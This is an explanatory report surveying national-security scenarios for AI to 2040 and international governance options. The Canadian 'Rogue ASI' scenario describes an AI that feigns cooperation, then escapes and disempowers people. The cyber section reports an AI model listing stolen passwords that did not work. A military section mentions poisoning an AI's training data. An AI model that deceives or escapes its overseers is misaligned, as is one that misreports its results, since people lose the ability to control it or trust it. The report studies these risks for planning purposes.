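# Military and national-security scenarios for AI to 2040, and what they imply for international governance

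## What is a national-security scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A national-security scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which planners write to test their plans rather than to predict what is most likely. Many scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) come from defence ministries, think tanks and AI researchers. They address how armed forces might use AI, whether a lead in it could upset the balance between major powers, and whether states would respond with common rules or abandon the ones they have. Some extend to 2040 and beyond, but many of those about very advanced AI stop at 2030, so the following decade gets much less attention.

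A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of war over Taiwan by 2035, readers can check that forecaster's record once the dates for enough such forecasts have passed. A scenario describes how the same war might unfold without estimating its probability. Its value depends on whether it helps a planner find a weakness in the plan, such as ammunition that would run out in the third week or a need for an ally's ports that nobody had asked to use.

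The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, released in September 2024, contains five scenarios of a future world order. In one of them, which the UK Defence Journal described in *UK explores possible future where Russia wins, China leads* (2024), Russia wins its war in Ukraine and China rises to lead a new order. If the British army planned to send a brigade to the Baltic states and counted on American aircraft to protect it, planners could use this scenario to ask whether the aircraft would come and what the brigade could do without them. They could learn from the answers without believing in the scenario. The Ministry of Defence says it does such work because planners may otherwise assume a future that fits what they already think.

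Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, take the same view of advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which was largely drafted by language models and directed and checked by the researchers, points out that defence planners argue about the odds of a crisis but prepare without waiting for agreement. They choose events that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle unprepared. A probability alone also gives officials little to act on, because a 20 per cent chance of an event does not show whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Planners still need probabilities, since a ministry with a limited budget has to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and that choice involves a rough forecast even if nobody writes it down.

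Writing about AI often blurs scenarios and forecasts, and readers will judge a scenario with dates by its accuracy, whatever its authors intended. *AI 2027*, whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, is a widely read scenario of AI systems that speed up their own development. In November 2026, Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, quoted Kokotajlo's current forecast that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", by which he means rapid gains once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats the original scenario as a forecast too, and criticizes it because AI systems inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter research tasks than it projected.

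### Five kinds of scenario

A simple way to build scenarios is to combine two major uncertainties, such as whether AI progress will be fast or slow and whether the major powers will cooperate or compete, and write up each of the four resulting futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a larger version of this method for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which covers events up to April 2025. The team began with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most for decisions and depended least on one another. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, or whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of the rest.

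Nine such questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team examined the answers in pairs and triplets, removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

Choosing which futures to discard takes judgement. CFG discarded those in which an American-Chinese AI race escalates without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become so high a security priority otherwise. That is open to doubt, since armed forces can race over drones and targeting software without automated AI research. CFG concedes that people differ over what is plausible, and it brought in outside experts to challenge its choices.

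A dated narrative follows a single timeline. Examples include *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 looks like*, from 2021, which CFG's team drew on. An author who must get from one year to the next has to explain what causes what, and readers can see where the chain is weak. But every added turn makes the whole story less likely. A narrative with ten independent turns, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true as told. Some narratives go well past the range where dates mean much. Defence Online (2026) reports that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has published science fiction for defence planners that runs as far as 2122. Sarma and colleagues think fiction may help with sharp breaks from trend, which extrapolation misses.

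Planners can also look for features that a set of futures share. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) takes the five worlds of *Global Strategic Trends* and classes features that appear in all of them as "good bets" for the design of future forces. This approach appeals to a ministry that has to buy ships that last thirty years. But five invented worlds are a small sample, and a feature may appear in all of them because the writers shared an assumption.

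In a played exercise, participants act as officials or commanders and decide how to respond to events the organisers introduce. RAND has run a series of these exercises on the "day after" the arrival of human-level AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the advice players gave in the 2024 exercises varied dramatically with how they defined such AI and how much warning they thought they had. Exercises are good evidence about how people reason under pressure, but poor evidence about what AI will be able to do, because the organisers decide that before play starts.

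Unlike scenarios and forecasts, recommended futures describe what should happen. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together in a voluntary worldwide effort. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. The slowdown may be desirable but unlikely. Arguments about AI governance often confuse whether a future is desirable with whether it is likely, though evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

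### How capable AI is, and how capable it might become

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other writers define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues refer to most economically valuable work, and some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually everything.

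Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that sound nearly alike. A scenario writer who announces "AGI in 2030" without defining AGI therefore doesn't tell the reader much.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Governments are interested in compute because it is physical, which makes it easier to observe and restrict than software. But it is a crude measure. Sarma and colleagues note that the same amount can yield systems of different ability, that developers can stay just under a legal threshold, and that companies often do not disclose the relevant figures.

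The newest measurements at the end of 2026 come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to a second-hand account, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI lags on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46 per cent success rate for the company's own agents on research tasks of two to four hours. Earlier in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic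 in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate, mostly because of help from AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### From a capability to a change in power

None of those measurements is about armed forces. Scenario writers often fail to separate three stages that may be years apart: a capability exists, armed forces adopt it, and society or the balance of power changes. These stages are adapted from the ones Sarma and colleagues distinguish for AI in general, in which a capability first exists, is then used in ordinary products and work, and then measurably affects the economy or security.

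Suppose that, in a test, a company's model plans an air campaign better than experienced staff officers do. An air force that wants this capability must still buy the model, connect it to secret data, train people, rewrite procedures and decide how far to trust its plans. Even then, the balance of power shifts only if the model changes what the air force can achieve against an opponent that has been adapting in the meantime.

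How long the gaps last is disputed. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help people put it to use faster. Armed forces probably fall somewhere in between, adopting software quickly and anything that needs a new aircraft or a new doctrine slowly. Because of these gaps, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. CFG's test for automated AI research, for example, depends only on capability. It is met once AI could speed up the research threefold, even if nobody deploys it.

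The stages do not always matter in that order. A dangerous cyberattack capability can do harm before many people have it. A government may also react to a capability it only believes its rival is about to get.

This report distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from decision support. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area, detects a radar and dives on it by itself. Decision support is software that analyses, recommends or ranks options for a human commander, who still makes the choice. The distinction is less clear in practice. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list is formally in charge but may contribute little to the decision.

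Both kinds can set off a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state might install decision support so that it can react faster to a missile attack. Its neighbour, unable to tell whether the system is for defence or for a quick first strike, may buy a similar one to be safe. Both states then have less time to check whether an alarm is false, even though neither wanted a war. A security dilemma can arise without an aggressor, unlike an ordinary arms race between states that mean each other harm.

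### What governance covers, and four paths it could take

In this report, international governance includes treaties, political declarations that are not legally binding, and understandings between two governments. It also includes export controls, because a state that refuses to sell advanced chips sets terms for others without their consent. Common technical standards, such as an agreed way to test a system before a military uses it, are also included.

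Agreements to limit AI depend on verification, which means checking that the other parties comply. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to establish what a piece of software can do or whether a copy exists elsewhere, which is why so many proposals focus on compute instead. States that cannot verify compliance can still adopt confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test. These modest steps lower the risk that states misread each other, without limiting anyone's forces.

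These instruments could combine in many ways. Four paths serve to sort them, and the sorting is this reference's own:

- Unrestrained rivalry, in which major powers compete in AI with no effective common limits.
- Managed rivalry, in which they compete but keep crisis channels and a few narrow limits.
- Verified agreement, in which they accept limits on AI that others can check.
- Dominance by one power, in which one state or bloc gains a lead large enough to set the rules alone.

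Three of the nine yes-or-no factors in CFG's work come close to these. The escalating rivalry factor requires that Washington and Beijing have both launched big projects to get ahead of each other, such as investments above 10 billion dollars. The multilateral agreement factor requires a binding framework that restricts the most advanced models and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. Managed rivalry has no counterpart on the list. A world with a working hotline and one narrow ban counts as "no agreement", the same as a world with no arrangements at all, although a crisis might go very differently in the two.

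CFG's "clear front-runner" is also a weaker condition than dominance. It describes a developer, possibly a private company, that is a year ahead. Dominance requires a state to turn such a lead into military or economic power that others cannot resist, so there could be a clear front-runner for years without any state becoming dominant.

The future can mix these paths. Two powers might accept inspections of AI in nuclear command while racing without limits in drones. Rivals can also move from one path to another. A managed rivalry may collapse in a crisis when nobody answers the hotline, a frightening accident may lead rivals to accept checks they had refused, and an agreement may last only until one party secretly pulls ahead. Each path's label therefore fits a particular period and field of competition better than the whole period to 2040.

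## What are armed forces doing with AI now, and what do their planners expect by 2040?

All four paths start from what armed forces do with AI at the end of 2026. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) observes that AI is already spreading widely and gaining new military and intelligence uses. Outsiders can see only part of this, because armed forces announce purchases and trials but rarely disclose how often soldiers use a system or how often it makes mistakes. The companies that sell the software also have an interest in making it sound good.

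### Targeting software, drones and cyber operations

Decision support is the best documented use. The American military's Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 project that taught software to recognise objects in drone video. The system combines satellite images, radar and other data on one map and flags possible targets. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. NATO bought a version in 2025.

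Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which proposes targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a second system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. How much thought officers give to each suggestion remains in dispute.

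Drones with some autonomy are also in use, though fewer than popular accounts suggest. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who met drone pilots and developers in Ukraine in 2024, found that both sides relied heavily on drones but flew most of them by remote control. Scharre points out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that such a drone depends completely on its radio link. Jamming the link usually defeats the drone, which gives developers a strong reason to add autonomy. Both sides have since fielded some drones that can track a target the pilot has picked and steer themselves over the final stretch if the signal fails. These are not autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here, because a person still selects the target.

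Claims that drones already choose their own targets are hard to confirm. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish whether the drones were operating autonomously. Video and wreckage rarely settle the question, because a strike looks the same whether a person or the drone chose the target. Other systems are still in trials. In 2025 the US Air Force began flying prototypes of uncrewed jets meant to accompany its piloted fighters.

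Much of the public evidence on AI in cyber operations comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It also reported that some of the passwords Claude listed as obtained did not work. Anthropic's account has some weight because the company could see its own model's activity, but outsiders cannot check the percentage or the attribution to China.

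Governments' stated policies allow considerable autonomy in weapons. The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, but a Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In January 2026 the department's leaders ordered a faster, "AI-first" build-up and asked for contracts that permit any lawful use. Those terms put them at odds with developers that set their own limits on use.

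Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, weapons and logistics. In 2022 China proposed at the United Nations to prohibit autonomous weapons that combine several extreme features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that can be switched off could apparently fall outside that ban. British policy, also from 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. None of these texts states how long an officer must spend on a decision, or how much the officer must know, for human involvement to count.

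### The UK's bets for 2040

Defence planners also have to consider what will replace such systems. In March 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence published a study of 2040, which it says is not official policy. Ministry staff scanned for trends and threats, and held workshops with officers, scientists and outside experts. They then worked out the implications for defence of the ministry's five future worlds, which differ in alliances, technology and society. Contributors included defence officials from the United States, Japan, Germany, Brazil and several other countries.

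Besides the good bets, which force designers should address directly, the study lists probable bets, which are features prominent in many of the worlds, and "high impact, low probability" bets, which are unlikely developments with far-reaching effects. The ministry advises planners either to prepare for these unlikely developments or to knowingly accept the risk of not preparing.

The ministry did not say how likely each of the five worlds is, so these labels are not probabilities. A feature that appears in four of the worlds does not therefore have an 80 per cent chance of occurring. The count shows only that a plan built around that feature would be useful in most of them.

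The ministry lists AI among the good bets, both as a growing part of military decision-making and as a way to combine data from many sensors. It expects weapons to become "more autonomous, precise, rapid and remote" and decision cycles to shrink from minutes to seconds. It pictures forces scattered over large areas, with units that use AI to operate independently when they lose contact with headquarters. Because cheap sensors make it hard to hide, armies would increasingly surprise their enemies by feeding false data to enemy sensors or exploiting the enemy's automated decisions.

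The study is more cautious about whether this helps the countries with the best technology. It also thinks technological superiority will probably be hard to maintain. The ministry expects large numbers of cheap, often commercial systems to counter some of the most advanced ones, and thinks obsolete equipment may be useful if an enemy cuts off satellites and networks. This fits the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones have destroyed expensive tanks. But the study is hard to use as a guide for buying equipment, because it gives reasons both to buy new systems and to keep old ones.

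The ministry describes human control in common military terms. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises a machine that proceeds unless stopped. If AI verifiably outperforms people, the ministry expects a further move to a human who only "starts the loop", and in some circumstances to no human at all. It warns that an enemy could poison the data an AI system learns from, making the system report a false threat, and that swarms of drones combined with AI advice could make a crisis move too fast for people to manage before a war starts.

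The study mentions AGI only briefly. It describes a step from AGI to superintelligence as feasible by 2040, and one of its low-probability bets is that superintelligence replaces AGI and that some actors adopt it more than others. Both passages assume that AGI will already exist, but the study doesn't define AGI, give a date for its arrival or include it in any of the three groups. It also doesn't address what an army should look like if AI could do most staff work as well as trained officers.

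### Four American futures from 2023

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* (2023) came out four months after ChatGPT and noted that general AI did not yet exist. It used a University of Hawaii method that describes four futures, in which a trend continues, runs into limits, jumps to something new or breaks down. Workshop participants sorted trends into these futures and could not put a trend and its direct opposite in the same one.

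In the "continued growth" scenario, AI is narrow, with each system doing one kind of task well. Sensors are everywhere, and AI sifts their data so quickly that an air force can threaten thousands of targets at once. Uncrewed aircraft routinely fly with crewed ones. But public fear of automation leads the United States to join a United Nations treaty in the early 2030s that keeps humans in or on the loop whenever forces use physical weapons. Worries about runaway automation also stop the Air Force from making full use of AI in command. It still keeps an edge because it combines information better and lets small teams decide for themselves.

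In the transformational future, armed forces take humans out of the loop for many tasks. Quantum computers speed up AI, and autonomous systems select and hit targets within seconds, some with munitions made in orbit. Cyber operations run too fast for anyone to change them much once they start, so commanders, lawyers and planners do their work beforehand, through war games and assessments of possible harm to civilians. Human judgment could therefore survive very fast warfare if it moves to the planning stage, though a plan may be wrong by the time the attack runs days later.

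In the constrained future, a weaker America faces close cooperation between China and Russia. Defences are so strong that the great powers are in a stalemate like that in the trenches of the First World War. American politicians will not let the military make full use of automated defences because of the danger to civilians, but competitors accept no such limit. AI-generated attacks disrupt Western networks, and intelligence agencies return to human analysts, who are slower but more trusted.

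That distrust spreads much further in the collapse future. AI and quantum computing reach small states, criminals and single hackers. Networks of automated accounts impersonate real people well enough to evade detection programs, and false data fills the sensors. Commanders can no longer tell which information is real. The automated systems that maintain aircraft fail, and the Air Force goes back to doing the work by hand.

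Some of this has dated. The scenarios give a lot of space to virtual worlds in which people live and work, and to quantum computers that determine what AI can do. They don't include general-purpose models that write software and carry out long research tasks, the kind that METR's measurements track in 2026. Their disagreement about human control has dated less. The same technology leads to a treaty in one scenario and to autonomous targeting in another, and much of the difference is due to politics.

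### The risk of having too little AI

Most of these studies raise concerns about what AI will do. In *What if the U.S. Military Neglects AI?*, an essay for an American commission on AI and security, Kallenborn (2019) instead asked what would happen to the United States if it reached 2040 with little military AI. In his scenario, budget cuts, isolation and unrest around the 2032 elections have stopped most programmes. He considered how the country would fare in three different worlds.

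In the world he calls AI Explosion, India and Pakistan fight a war in 2034 with autonomous weapons on both sides. The losing side pairs its machines with people, which makes its forces more flexible and wins it some clever local victories. The winner sends waves of self-organising robots and has rebuilt its factories, supply and repair around them. The United States loses its advantage in conventional war, though nuclear weapons still protect it from destruction. In AI Trinity, AI threatens those weapons too, and the United States is "no longer a serious global power".

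The essay's third world, AI Fizzle, offers a case against spending heavily on AI. In this scenario, AI saves money on logistics but does little else, because a well-placed jammer or microwave weapon can stop even a large swarm. A country that neglected AI would have lost little, and might even be safer if it had spent the money on something better.

Kallenborn suggested in 2019 that battlefield dominance by robots might require human-level AI, which he expected to take 80 years or more. Few forecasters would now give so late a date, which removes one of the two arguments for his Fizzle world. The other argument, that jamming can disrupt even well-designed drones, still holds. But jamming works much less well against a drone that needs no radio link, and Kallenborn expected greater autonomy to reduce the harm from jamming. He recommended measures that would help in all three of his worlds,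 such as better electronic warfare and cyber security.

### What AI could change on the battlefield

Kallenborn's worlds depend on whether AI makes an army better at fighting, which is hard to answer in general. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six others at RAND split the question into four contests that occur in most wars: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

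Western forces have long relied on small numbers of very good weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the RAND work in which 950 cheap drones beat better ones. The reasoning goes back to a model from the time of the First World War, usually known as Lanchester's square law. Suppose that two sides have A and B drones left, and that each drone on the first side destroys enemy drones at rate a, and each on the second at rate b. If every drone can fire at any enemy, the losses are

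dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. A side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in direct proportion to its quality. A force of 100 drones would need each one to be more than 90 times as effective to beat 950 cheap drones, since 9.5 squared is about 90.

If each drone needs a trained pilot and a radio link, flying 950 at once is as much a staffing problem as an industrial one. AI that flies the drones removes that limit. But the law makes the large assumption that every drone can reach the fight. Cheap drones tend to have short range, which is a bigger problem across the western Pacific than in eastern Ukraine. The law's arithmetic also fails if one weapon can disable many drones at once.

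A 2019 article in War on the Rocks argued that AI could help armies hide just as much as it helps them find enemy forces. Most people expect it to favor the finder, since software can search more images than any staff of analysts. But an army could also use AI to plan deceptions and flood enemy sensors with convincing fakes, which the article called "fog of war machines". A program that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, and the hider can spoil these by adding signs of fakery to its own real signals. The enemy would then be unable to make sense of the data from sensors worth billions of dollars.

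AI could also make command either more centralised or less. It might let a general at headquarters take in everything and direct every unit, or let a unit that has lost contact plan for itself. RAND's researchers lean towards decentralised command and recommend mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Central control is attractive as long as the network works, but a competent enemy will attack the network first.

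AI that finds a flaw in software can help an attacker exploit it or a defender repair it. The defender has to install the repair on every affected machine, including old, hard-to-update computers inside weapons, while the attacker needs only one that was missed. But the defender can search its own code before anyone attacks. The RAND team advises building for cyber resilience, which means being able to keep fighting after a break-in.

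The report recommends that the American military look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Burdette and the other researchers call the assessment preliminary, and it rests more on reasoning about mechanisms than on evidence from wars. But it is more helpful than a claim that AI will "transform warfare", because each contest can be tracked separately. For example, AI might favour the side with more drones in one contest and the side that hides in another.

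### Absorbing AI

Senior national-security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast: "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat".

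Another interviewee thought the problem was a lack of "visceral belief", since leaders have heard what AI can do but have not experienced it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, complained that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add. Pruet and colleagues therefore want officials and operators to train with the systems themselves.

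In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, a student project at the US Army War College, five American officers reached a similar conclusion (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024). They judged it 71 to 85 per cent likely that closer work between people and machines would fundamentally reshape war between 2030 and 2040, but unlikely that the change would be even. They expected the largest gains in command and movement, mainly through training and policy, and the least change in buildings and other facilities. The percentage makes this a forecast, but it will be hard to score because people in 2040 could still disagree about whether war has been "fundamentally" reshaped.

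The scenarios fit the argument too. Both sides in Kallenborn's 2034 war have robots, and the side that reorganised its industry around them wins. In the Air Force's continued growth future, the United States stays ahead of rivals with equal technology because it organises its forces better. But these wars are invented and their writers chose the winners, so they show what experienced planners believe.

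Absorption may not always matter more. Some uses need little of it. A small team with a capable model can attack a foreign network without a new doctrine or a new kind of brigade, so cyber operations may change sooner than land warfare. AI may also make absorption easier by writing the software that connects it to old systems or by training the officers who use it. And the argument assumes that rivals have access to roughly equal technology. If one country's AI produced decades of weapons research in a few years, as Pruet and colleagues imagine for the sensors that detect submarines, a rival with excellent training and procurement could still be outmatched.

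Danzig's argument seems right for the AI available in early 2026. Researchers at OpenAI, a company with good reason to claim more, wrote that AI's output could not yet change the foundations of a nation's power, either because AI was not capable enough or because people had not yet found the right methods. Whether the argument holds to 2040 depends on how large the gaps in capability become.

### International rules in the planners' futures

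The defence studies cover rules in much less detail than weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that states may increasingly reject binding treaties and prefer informal arrangements on single issues, and that adversaries will exploit unclear law, including the law on autonomous systems. Its "high impact, low probability" developments include superintelligence, general war in space, and a future in which actors respect established international law and introduce norms to regulate new technology.

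The ministry gives no separate explanation for that judgment, and other passages in the same study are less pessimistic. They say that shared dangers could lead to a new kind of multilateralism, and suggest that arms control might shift from counting weapons to limiting their quality and effects. That would suit AI, since someone could count an army's drones and still know little about what their software can do. The judgment also links breaking old laws with failing to agree on new ones, but states could break old laws in many places and still agree on one new rule about, say, AI and nuclear weapons.

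Unlike most such studies, the U.S. Air Force's imagined a treaty on autonomous weapons, but from the perspective of a force that has to operate under one. The Air Force didn't say whether China or Russia joined, or how inspectors would deal with a software update that removed human control after an inspection. In the same future, adversaries ignore the bans on chemical and biological weapons, so a reader might well conclude that the treaty binds only the United States. The transformational future is worse. States leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and agree to ban the manipulation of human thought, but exempt security forces and intelligence agencies.

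RAND's four competitions concern how to fight and do not cover rules. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a chapter listed by RAND, gives rules more weight. It treats measures to reduce the risks of an AI race as essential to stability, along with responsible adoption.

Force designers can reasonably assume that rules may fail, because an army that wrongly counts on a treaty may lose a war. But this assumption can feed a security dilemma if each side buys weapons that can work without human approval because it expects the other to do so. Studies of what forces would look like under an agreement, and of what evidence each side would need to trust it, would give governments something to compare with the arms they now plan to buy.

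## What futures do scenario writers see if AI matches or exceeds human experts?

Most force planners assume that people will still do the hardest thinking in 2040. Other writers consider what would happen if AI did it as well as human experts, or better. They ask who would hold power and whether rival states could avoid a war over it. Most of their scenarios date from 2025 or 2026, and many end badly because the writers chose futures that would expose dangers.

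### Canada's five futures

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the futures the group considered and its views on them.

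Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their five scenarios from 30 possible combinations of three variables. The first is the course of AI capabilities to 2030, with five options from a stall to superintelligence. The second is whether users can reliably control the systems. The third is whether there are many leading developers, two or only one.

These scenario writers preferred extreme futures because they thought governments neglect them. They left out futures in which AI advances no further than AGI, reasoning that the owner of one human-level system could run many fast copies, and that superintelligence would follow almost immediately. They kept two futures in which people control a superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control, although the writers think it highly unlikely by 2030.

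In "AI Stall", AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026, and nobody expects a route to AGI before 2050. The systems become reliable and spread everywhere. The leading AI powers pull further ahead of countries without AI, but the balance among the superpowers hardly changes. Autonomous weapons become cheap. Cass-Beggs and da Mota seem undecided about who gains from that, since they expect openings for lesser powers in one passage and an advantage for the wealthiest states in another. The main security risk is misuse by criminals and terrorists. They advise promoting adoption, strengthening cyber defences and tightening the rules on autonomous weapons.

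"Precarious Precipice" describes a 2030 in which AI falls just short of AGI. It can finish tasks that take an expert several hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots are at work. METR's results from November 2026 suggest that part of this scenario has arrived early, though not the robots. The military danger is that a sudden breakthrough might let one state find and destroy the mobile missiles or submarines that give another its second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate.

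Governments on the precipice also have to decide how much AI to adopt. They fall behind if they adopt too little, but if they adopt too much, they depend on systems that may fail together, or they hand over so many decisions that people gradually lose influence. A country can't easily limit itself to a safe level while its competitors adopt more. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend joint limits, for example on AI in nuclear launch, and monitoring of AI research for signs of a sudden jump. They also mention a variant in which governments ban AGI to keep AI at this level. They think such a world could be prosperous and much less precarious, but hard to maintain.

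In "Hypercompetition", two or more controllable superintelligences appear at about the same time, and each gives its owner "effective omnipotence" over anyone without one. In one version the owners are five companies, two American, two Chinese and one from elsewhere, and their governments either leave them alone or take orders from them. In the other version Washington and Beijing have each merged their companies into a state project. Neither can defeat the other without great damage to itself, which might produce a stable standoff, but the early phase is the most dangerous because the balance has not yet settled. Besides international cooperation to prevent war, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose agreed protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that an attack on a data centre would not set off a much larger conflict.

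In "Hyperpower", the owner of the only superintelligence can control it and uses it to hold back everyone else. This risks a global tyranny that might never end. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even an old democracy's courts and parliament could restrain a leader who commanded both the superintelligence and the army. They suggest that rival military powers control it together, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. This would be difficult because the country in front would have to give up its lead.

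Workshop participants discussed an American and a Chinese version of this future. They saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk of American control, because an adversary might attack before the gap became too wide. Some called Chinese control "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. When asked what Canada should do if American politics weakened the alliance, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with Washington. These answers are better evidence of how participants saw the two countries than of what either would do with a superintelligence.

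In "Rogue ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), reckless companies have beaten cautious ones in the race, and developers have built an AI that nobody can control. It pretends to cooperate until it no longer needs people, then destroys or disempowers them. Having a stronger army than one's rival offers no protection. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose preventing this through a binding agreement that includes at least the leading AI powers. As a last resort, they want plans to isolate or destroy the AI's data centre, and to shut down large parts of the internet if the AI has escaped.

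They divide their proposals into "no regrets" measures that would help in most of these futures, such as shared monitoring of AI incidents, and "necessary bets" that address one of them, such as the ability to stop anyone anywhere from creating a superintelligence. They would start on both now. They think even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for a stall is to remove regulations that slow adoption, while the bet for the precipice includes possible limits on how much of society AI may automate. A government would have trouble doing both, and might not know for some years which of the two futures it was in.

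### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published by RAND in July 2025, gives more attention to which country wins. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drafted its scenarios from the literature and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, a higher bar than "most cognitive work". It assumes that AGI is possible and will be transformative, but gives no date for it.

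Pavel and colleagues describe eight futures by combining two dimensions. The first is whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads. The second is whether AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The researchers acknowledge that the two dimensions influence each other. Cheaper training, for instance, would bring in more developers and also make it harder for any one country to dominate.

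"Cold War 2" is a close race between the United States and China. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, and both end up with roughly equal AGI. They compete to tie other countries to their own systems and deploy autonomous aircraft, ships, submarines and cyber weapons. Their disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea continue. Neither dares to slow down, and they hardly coordinate on safety. The greatest fear is a war started by a misjudgement or an unintended encounter between machines. Pavel and colleagues think unofficial talks between experts from the two countries could help.

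The scenario writers class this as a future that empowers America's adversaries, even though the two sides are about equal, because the United States has lost its former edge. The grid is based on Washington's view of success. A planner in India or Brazil might care more about whether the rivals avoid war than about which is slightly ahead.

In "The New '90s", named after the decade when the United States had no equal, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI turns out to be much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control of development and stops the technology from spreading. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The United States gains in research, growth and military strength, and decides who else may have access. For this to happen, American export controls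 and security must work, the AI must do what its developers intend, and the United States must not need much help from other countries.

Allies matter much more in the "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies" scenario, in which the United States and its partners share AI while keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The scenario assumes that AI helps cyber defenders about as much as attackers, which makes wide use safer. This assumption accounts for much of the difference between the coalition and an American monopoly.

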